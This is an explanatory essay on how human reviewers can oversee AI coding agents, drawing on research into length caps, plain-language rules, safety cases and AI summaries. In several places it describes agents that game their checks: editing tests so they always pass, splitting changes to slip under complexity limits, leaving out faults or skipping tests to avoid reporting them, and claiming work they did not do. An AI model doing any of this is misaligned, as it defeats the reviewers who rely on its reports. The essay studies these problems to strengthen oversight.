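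Automatic tests are a weaker kind of certificate because they cover only the cases that someone chose. They also protect the engineer only if the agent can't change them. Li and colleagues note that in slightly faulty training environments, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide what a proof or set of tests has to establish, ideally before the agent starts work.

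## Length limits and plain-language rules

Most of what the engineer reviews will never come with a machine-checkable proof, so her company may try to make the material easier to read. The company could use four kinds of rule. A cap limits a report's length or number of items. A fixed format sets out which facts go where, like the nutrition table on a cereal box. A plain-language requirement covers wording and sentence structure. A complexity limit restricts the change under review, for example by letting an agent alter at most 400 lines of code at a time.

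| Rule | What it makes easier | How a sender that wants approval might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on length | Getting through the material | Leave out the items most likely to cause a rejection |
| Fixed format | Finding a fact and comparing it across changes | Put bad news where the format has no heading for it |
| Plain-language duty | Understanding each sentence | Make the change itself more intricate |
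| Complexity limit | Understanding how the change works | Split one change into several that each stay under the limit |

These responses assume that she approves by default. If she rejects by default, the sender would probably write briefly and clearly without any rule.

### Splitting a charge into parts

Persson shows that a plain-language duty, meant to stop a sender from burying a required disclosure in padding, can push the sender to make the product itself more complex instead, by dividing it into more parts that all matter. A landlord, for example, could replace a single rent with separate charges for maintenance, utilities, parking and moving in. A seller could also combine fees with discounts and rewards that partly cancel them out.

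Suppose a change would move the company's payments to an outside processor and save $62,000 a month before the processor's charges. The charges depend on 20 independent conditions, each equally likely to add nothing or $5,000 a month. The engineer expects a total of $50,000, so she approves by default. But there is about a 13% chance that the total will be $65,000 or more, and then the company loses money.

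She has time to work out two charges. If the processor bills everything as one charge, she finds the total and rejects every loss-making deal. If it bills ten charges, each covering two conditions, she approves whatever she finds. Even if both charges she studies are $10,000, the worst case, she still expects the other eight to average $5,000 each, for a total of $60,000, which is low enough for her to approve.

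| Number of charges | Highest total she could expect after studying two | Loss-making deals approved, out of 100 deals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $100,000 | 0 |
| 4 | $75,000 | 9.5 |
| 5 | $70,000 | 10.9 |
| 10 | $60,000 | 13.2 |
| 20 | $55,000 | 13.2 |

The processor's real total is the same in every row, and each charge could be explained in plain English. Persson proves that as adding extra parts comes to take almost no effort, the sender keeps adding them until the reader does no better than if she had read nothing. The paper supports this with examples but doesn't measure how often plain-language duties have this effect.

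A fixed format that requires a single total could defeat the processor, because charges in dollars can be added up. Code has no such total, so if an agent splits one function into six that depend on one another, no figure at the top of the report can replace understanding how they interact. Persson concludes that regulators may have to control the design of the product, which is much harder. When US officials pressed for simpler credit cards, the banks' trade association strongly opposed them.

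A complexity limit protects the reviewer only if it covers everything she has to understand together. An agent could split a 2,000-line change into five 400-line changes that are each harmless alone, but the second and fifth could cause a fault when they interact. The limit also needs an exception for work that is complex for good reason, such as code that applies tax rules, and someone other than the agent should decide when it applies.

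### What a cap leaves out

In the earlier example, the engineer who approved by default stopped checking reports once they reached 50 items, so she let through 40 faulty changes in every 100. Suppose her company now caps reports at 25 items. Each check still takes effort worth 0.01, and catching a faulty change is still worth 1. The effect of the cap depends on which items are left out.

| The 25 items that remain | Does she check them? | Faulty changes approved, out of 100 changes |
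|---|---|---|
| Contain every fault, because the rest were padding | Yes | 0 |
| Contain 80% of the faults | Yes | 8 |
| Contain 50% of the faults | No | 40 |
| Contain none, though she believes they contain 80% | Yes | 40 |

Removing half the items at random doesn't help, because checking the remaining 25 is no more worthwhile than checking 25 of the original 50. The reviewer starts to check only if the remaining half contains at least 56% of the faults. In the last row, she is worse off than with no cap, because she reads all 25 items, finds no faults and approves the faulty changes with more confidence than before.

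A length cap therefore protects the reviewer if the missing material was irrelevant, or if whoever chooses what stays knows where faults tend to be and has no interest in approval. A sender that shares her aims can also help her by leaving things out, as in the theory of attention management, but only by following a rule designed for that purpose. A length cap doesn't specify what to leave out. If she rejects changes by default, a cap may also remove the evidence that would have convinced her to accept a sound one.

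Length limits can still make an AI less persuasive. In one experiment, an AI lost its persuasive advantage over trained debaters when it was limited to short, slow replies. The experiment measured how much people changed their opinions, not whether they judged better.

### Shorter prospectuses, similar choices

In 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed letting mutual funds send investors a summary of two to four pages instead of the full prospectus, which sometimes ran to hundreds of pages. This "Summary Prospectus" has a length cap and must cover the same topics for every fund, including fees, risks and past returns. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, tested the proposal on 186 administrative and technical staff at Harvard.

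Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. The researchers later paid them 0.1% of what one of the two portfolios was worth, or about $100. A third of the participants received full prospectuses, a third received only summaries, and a third received summaries and could ask for the full versions, though very few did.

People given summaries took an average of 22.5 minutes to choose funds, compared with 31.2 for those given full prospectuses. The fees and past returns of the funds they chose did not differ significantly. For stock funds that participants would hold for one month, total fees averaged 3.16% with summaries and 2.92% without, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that summaries reduced fees by more than about 0.2 percentage points. People with summaries were not clearly more confident in their choices either.

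Both groups overpaid in sales charges. Half the participants would hold their funds for only a month, so they should have avoided funds that charged for buying or selling. They chose funds whose sales charges averaged 3%, which was 2 percentage points above the lowest available. That choice made sense only if they expected those funds to outperform the cheapest ones by about 24 percentage points a year. The summaries listed the charges near the beginning, so participants probably didn't understand what the charges implied, or gave them too little weight. Only about a fifth of participants knew what a money market fund holds.

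The time saved was also small compared with the reduction in length. People who had full prospectuses spent less than four minutes on each of the eight funds, so they were already skipping most of the text. A length cap saves little time when it removes text that people would have skipped anyway. Even so, an engineer with a long review queue would benefit from reaching equally good decisions in 28% less time.

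Shortening a document can introduce errors. Beshears and colleagues made mistakes in their summaries of two funds and had to discard the data from 125 participants.

Making options easy to compare doesn't guarantee good choices either. Jin and colleagues cite research on 23,894 employees of a US firm who chose among health plans that differed only in their premiums and how they shared costs. Most chose a plan that was financially worse than another on offer, and overspent by the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. A fixed format protects a reviewer if its designer knows in advance which facts matter and the reviewer knows what they imply. An entry reading "database migration: irreversible" does little for an engineer who doesn't understand that she can't undo a mistake.

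Required formats also affect where senders put their effort. Jin and colleagues note that firms required to disclose a few aspects of quality may improve those and neglect the rest. Persson gives the example of food producers, who must list ingredients but not "incidental additives" and so have a reason to replace an unpopular ingredient with several additives that do the same job. An agent required to report test failures could similarly avoid reporting a failure by not running the test. Requiring a list of the tests that were not run would close that gap, as long as someone other than the agent compiled it.

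### Plain English in company filings

Since October 1998, companies offering shares to the US public have had to write the cover page, summary and risk factors of their prospectuses in plain English. The rule calls for short sentences, everyday words and the active voice, and discourages legal jargon and double negatives. The SEC (1998) also gave guidance on making the whole document clear, and its handbook lists superfluous words to avoid.

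Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, studied filings from 1994 to 2009 and found that the rule substantially changed how companies wrote. Firms also became more likely to improve the style of their annual reports, which the rule did not cover, before issuing new shares. This fits the idea that senders write clearly when they need the reader to act. Investors don't buy new shares by default, so a company raising money has a reason to be understood. These companies may also have expected closer attention from the regulator.

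In *Regulating Substance Through Form*, McClane (2018) used a program to count breaches of the SEC's style rules in 2,255 prospectuses for initial public offerings. The regulations made the prospectuses plainer, but the effect faded over the years. Some of the SEC's attempts to regulate style had no effect, and some made the writing worse in the sections they targeted.

Meanwhile, the average prospectus grew from just under 43,000 words in 2000 to over 115,000 in 2015. At 240 words a minute, reading time rose from three hours to eight. Much of the text was generic language that companies had copied from earlier deals. No one has shown that the plain-English rule caused this growth, but the rule could not prevent it because the SEC does not limit the length of filings. Readers can therefore have more work overall even when the rule makes each sentence easier to read.

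It is harder to say whether plainer writing informed investors. McClane measured this indirectly through underpricing, which occurs when a company sells its shares for less than the market would pay, often because investors are uncertain about the company. Companies whose prospectuses broke the style rules tended to have more underpricing, but the link between good overall scores and less underpricing was not statistically significant. Companies with little to hide may also write more clearly, so investors may have felt better informed because of that openness rather than the writing itself.

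An AI agent could satisfy most of these style rules in seconds, and a program could check every report, so compliance might fade less than it did with company lawyers. Passing those checks would be weak evidence that the engineer understood the change. "The transfer may run twice" is short and active, but she still needs to know when that happens and what follows. A plain-language duty protects her if wording is the main obstacle, somebody keeps enforcing the duty, and the sender can't shift the complexity from the report to the change itself.

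### A safety case that nobody used

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe to use. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent investigation, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed obvious risks.

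The manufacturer took four years to complete the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it, but did not properly resolve 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The Air Force accepted the work during a slide presentation, and very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the document existed.

The review criticised military safety cases in general for "bureaucratic length" and "obscure language". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that bulk often served to justify the consultants' invoices. Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, so readers could not easily tell which mattered. Audits tended to check whether the authors had followed the process rather than whether the argument was right.

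A page limit alone might not have saved the aircraft. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, but the same authors could have missed that risk in ten pages. A fixed format that listed every unresolved risk on the first page might have helped more, because the people who signed off the work would have seen that four in ten risks were still open.

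Haddon-Cave recommended one concise document for each type of aircraft, supported by a single register of risks. Front-line crews and engineers would help write the document, and its name would change from "safety case" to "risk case" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He also cited Lord Cullen, who investigated a British rail disaster and thought that a safety case need not contain the details of each risk if it pointed to where readers could find them.

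A short document can keep the details that a length limit would cut by telling readers where to find them. But few of the Harvard participants asked for the full prospectus when it was available, and a busy engineer may be no more likely to open an appendix. Referring her to the details protects her if someone else is assigned to compare the short version with the full record. These recommendations come from experienced investigators, not from trials. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 review of the research, finds little work that tests whether safety-case methods achieve their purpose.

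### Concise and complete

The EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 13 requires these systems to come with instructions that include "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that is relevant and comprehensible to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls automation bias.

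Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall into neither group.

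Instructions that must be "complete" are harder to keep "concise". Article 13 lists 12 kinds of information that the instructions must contain, from accuracy figures to maintenance needs, though some are required only where relevant. It sets no maximum length and does not say which items should come first. A provider worried about penalties has more reason to include a doubtful item than to omit it, because a regulator can identify a missing item more easily than an unnecessary page. The forthcoming standards could reduce this problem by setting an order and requiring the known limitations at the beginning.

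The instructions also describe the system as a whole, while overseers mostly read about individual decisions. A company could supply an excellent ten-page guide to its agent and still send each reviewer 200 log files a day. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. A regulator might apply that requirement to the log files, but it includes no measure of how much a person can review.

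Article 14's duty on automation bias addresses the reviewer's judgement more directly, but awareness of the bias may not be enough. Only about one in eight participants in Jin and colleagues' experiment seemed naive about long reports, yet readers still guessed too high on average, apparently in part because some overrated their own arithmetic. A provider could make the warning more useful by giving overseers the system's measured error rate for the kind of case they are reviewing. A deployer could check whether overseers act on the warning by occasionally adding a case with a known fault.

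## Summaries and who writes them

Unlike a length cap, a summary leaves the full report available, so the engineer can read the summary first and then decide whether she needs the report. In the economic models, the summary is a second signal about the same change. An accurate summary contains nothing she couldn't learn from the report, but it takes far less effort to read. A sender that shares her aims can even use simple messages to make her read more carefully. It is hard to know what to conclude when a summary doesn't mention something, and the answer depends on who wrote it.

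### Three authors, one omission

Suppose 30% of database migrations are irreversible, and the summary of a change doesn't mention whether its migration is. If the agent that made the change wrote the summary and wants approval, it has no reason to mention that the migration is irreversible. If it always mentioned when a migration was reversible, the omission would prove that this one isn't. But a summary has to leave most things out, so the agent may sometimes leave out that a migration is reversible too.

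A summariser that the engineer chose, such as a separate AI model with no stake in approval, would do the opposite, flagging irreversible migrations and passing over reversible ones as unremarkable. If the summary follows a fixed template with a heading for reversibility, she doesn't have to infer anything, because a blank entry would be obvious. If the template has no such heading, she can't learn anything from the omission.

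| Who writes the summary | What the author mentions | Chance the migration is irreversible if the summary omits the subject |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which wants approval | Half of reversible migrations, no irreversible ones | 46% |
| A summariser the engineer chose | 90% of irreversible migrations, no reversible ones | 4% |
| A template with no heading for it | Neither | 30% |

An engineer who treats the agent's summary as independently written would therefore mistake a 46% risk for a 4% one.

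Coding agents usually write the descriptions of their own changes. *Information Needs in Code Review* by Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) cites a study of 23,247 changes by agents, in which the most common mismatch was a description claiming work absent from the code. However, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally matched their edits closely in meaning. Both can be true, because a description that covers 29 files correctly and omits the thirtieth would still score well on overall similarity.

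### A summary that misses one fault in ten

Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault. Anyone who reads the full report will find the fault. The summary mentions it 90% of the time and never reports a fault that isn't there. The engineer gains 1 by approving a sound change and loses 10 by approving a faulty one. Reading a full report takes effort worth 0.1, and reading a summary takes 0.01.

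| What she reads | Full reports read | Faulty changes approved | Net gain per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every full report, no summaries | 100 | 0 | 70.0 |
| Every summary, then the full report if the summary mentions no fault | 82 | 0 | 70.8 |
| Summaries only | 0 | 2 | 59.0 |

The summary helps her slightly if she uses it well. But if she believes it misses only 1% of faults, she expects a net gain of 77 from reading summaries alone, so she stops opening the reports and ends up worse off than if she had no summaries. She should stop opening the reports only if the summary misses fewer than about 4% of serious faults.

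She might also stop because it is in her own interest. If she lost only 3 for approving a faulty change, relying on summaries would raise her net gain from 70 to 73, even if she knew the true miss rate. The payments system's customers would still get two faulty changes in every 100, up from none.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models people checking AI drafts and finds that overestimating an AI's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, and errors are common enough that everyone checks a little. A worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors turn that into a net loss of 33 minutes. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes.

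If the summaries miss faults at random, the engineer can measure how often by reading a large random sample of full reports. Among 100 reports, she would find about 20 serious faults, two of them missing from the summaries. That result is compatible with a true miss rate from 1% to 32%. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, the summaries would have to include 73 serious faults in a row before she could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 4%. She would need to read about 365 reports to find that many.

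Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. The same method would work for testing a summariser, and it is quicker than waiting for faults to occur naturally because every report the tester checks then contains one.

A second summariser could help even more. If two summarisers each miss 10% of faults independently, both will miss only 1% of faults. But if they run on the same AI model, they may miss exactly the same faults. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which an AI reports the majority view of a scientific literature that includes AI-written papers containing the same errors the AI makes. If careful papers are right 80% of the time, they reliably outvote those errors only while AI-written papers make up less than 37.5% of the literature.

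### When the sender chooses what to leave out

A sender who omits 10% of the faults can do far more damage than random misses at the same rate. Suppose two of the 20 serious faults are in code that transfers money, and each of these does 10 units of harm while each of the others does one. Random misses would leave an average of 3.8 units of harm per 100 changes out of the summaries, compared with 20 units if the sender omits exactly those two faults.

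A random sample would show about the same miss rate in both cases. If the engineer read ten of the 100 reports at random, she would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two worst faults. If ten of the changes touch the transfer code and she reads those, she sees both. She should still read a few others at random.

A reviewer who checks each line of a summary against the full record can find false statements but not omissions. To find omissions, she has to start from the record, list the facts that would change her decision, and look for each one in the summary. The record also has to come from a source other than the sender, such as automatically saved test results, because a sender that writes both documents can leave a fault out of both.

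### How accurate AI summaries are

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the abstracts and articles they summarised. It counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category without any quantity, described past results in the present tense, or recommended an action. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, and in 80 of its summaries when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. The same prompt reduced the number for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31 to 24. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts.

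A broad conclusion may still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the evidence justified it. But a missing qualification could easily mislead the engineer. She might approve a change if the summary says "the change passes its tests", but question it if the summary makes the narrower claim that "the change passed the 40 tests that ran".

Newer models have since replaced all of these, but they have not closed the gap with people. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), evaluators compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored better on how much they conveyed and how faithful they were to the source, while those two models scored better on coherence. A reviewer who judged a summary by how well it read could therefore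 pick the less informative one.

The remaining mistakes seem to be mostly omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers about research papers, though the true rate of such errors could still be up to about 4%. But the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. *Gavel* (2026) also found that models summarising court cases were more likely to omit key information than to invent it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

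Results vary too much between tasks to give the engineer a usable figure. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates of invented content ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared AI and expert summaries of knee rehabilitation advice and found no clear difference, but the sample was too small to show that the two were equally good. The 10% in the example is an illustration, so a company would have to measure the rate for its own reports.

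### What reviewers do with summaries

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people oversee an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the second, participants judged the agent's answers using one of three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the text. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

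People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible plan can contain a badly executed step.

The third study compared the agent's ordinary log with a new display that added a checklist, a short summary and links to the relevant parts of the log. The results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either version. When they caught one, they did so in 230 seconds instead of 271. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. (Summaries of reasoning traces also did little to stop people accepting wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment.)

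One likely reason for the misplaced confidence is that the checklist followed a template but took its content from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green tick.

Two smaller studies of agent logs had more encouraging results. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people validated an agent's work more successfully with a view of its workflow than with a chat log, though in one task only two of six people using the workflow view found the error. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered some questions about agent logs roughly a minute faster with a structured display.

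The clearest benefit came from a task where the summariser worked for the reviewer. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant for a Los Angeles court that decides debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. The companies bringing these cases buy debts and file about 55 pages per case. Lawyers and court staff set out seven legal requirements, and the assistant recommended a verdict on each, with quotations from the files.

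The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, half of whom worked without it. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher and reviewing took 26% less time. Students with the assistant caught 94% of cases in which the company had asked for too much, compared with 61% for students without it. They also followed some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students got right, but these losses were smaller than the gains.

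The fixed list of requirements may have helped on its own. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. Students who had the list but no other help rejected 73% of cases with such defects. But these students also had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff averaged about four.

Worledge and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 law students. Highlighting the important passages of a legal complaint reduced working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Readers of a highlighted document still have the original text, so they don't have to wonder how accurately someone condensed it.

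Reviewers may take longer if they feel responsible for checking additional AI output. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which showing reviewers AI-written corrections alongside the code increased review time by 5.5%. The increase disappeared when the corrections were hidden until a reviewer opened them.

### Links from each line to its evidence

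Layered disclosure links every line of a short summary to its evidence in the full record. Estes and colleagues propose this for code review. Each item in the summary would cite a step in the agent's log, and a program would confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text. The summary would also separate the agent's explanations from recorded results, and show whether a passing test belonged to the project or was a script the agent wrote.

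Such links make it harder to fabricate claims, but they don't show what a summary leaves out. Estes and colleagues propose partly addressing this by also listing edits the agent abandoned, files it read but didn't change, and requirements it never acted on. They have not yet tested the proposal on reviewers.

The available evidence suggests that people follow links selectively. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some people skipped some of the screenshots when several supported one claim, and some accepted wrong answers because evidence was present. Only half the participants in that study used the agent's full log. All 12 participants in the third study used it after the researchers linked the checklist directly to it, although other parts of the display had changed too.

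The court assistant avoided part of this problem by printing the quotation beside each recommendation, so students saw some evidence without clicking. An engineer could likewise see the failed test's output under the line that describes it. She would still need to open the log to check whether the quoted output left out an important condition.

### Who checks the summariser

An AI summariser can also fail, so someone has to oversee it. Giving that job to another AI model doesn't necessarily help. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges consultation transcripts, each with two clinical notes, one intact and one containing an error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

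They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged only 37% of notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) instead alters a single fact in the source and measures how much less likely the same summary becomes. This technique did only slightly better than guessing once the researchers allowed for harmless rewording.

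The best reply to the objection is that a summariser is easier to test than the agent. A company can give the summariser a report with a known fault and see whether the summary mentions it, whereas judging the agent's work requires finding out whether a new change is sound. The same tests cover every summary the system writes, at least until it is updated or has to summarise a new kind of change. Cheap automatic checks can supplement these tests. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), an omission detector for hospital summaries, takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

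This reply works only if the company can define a serious fault. When Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement was substantial when two models graded details by written criteria. The company would therefore need a written list of facts that a summary must never omit, chosen by people who know the payments system.
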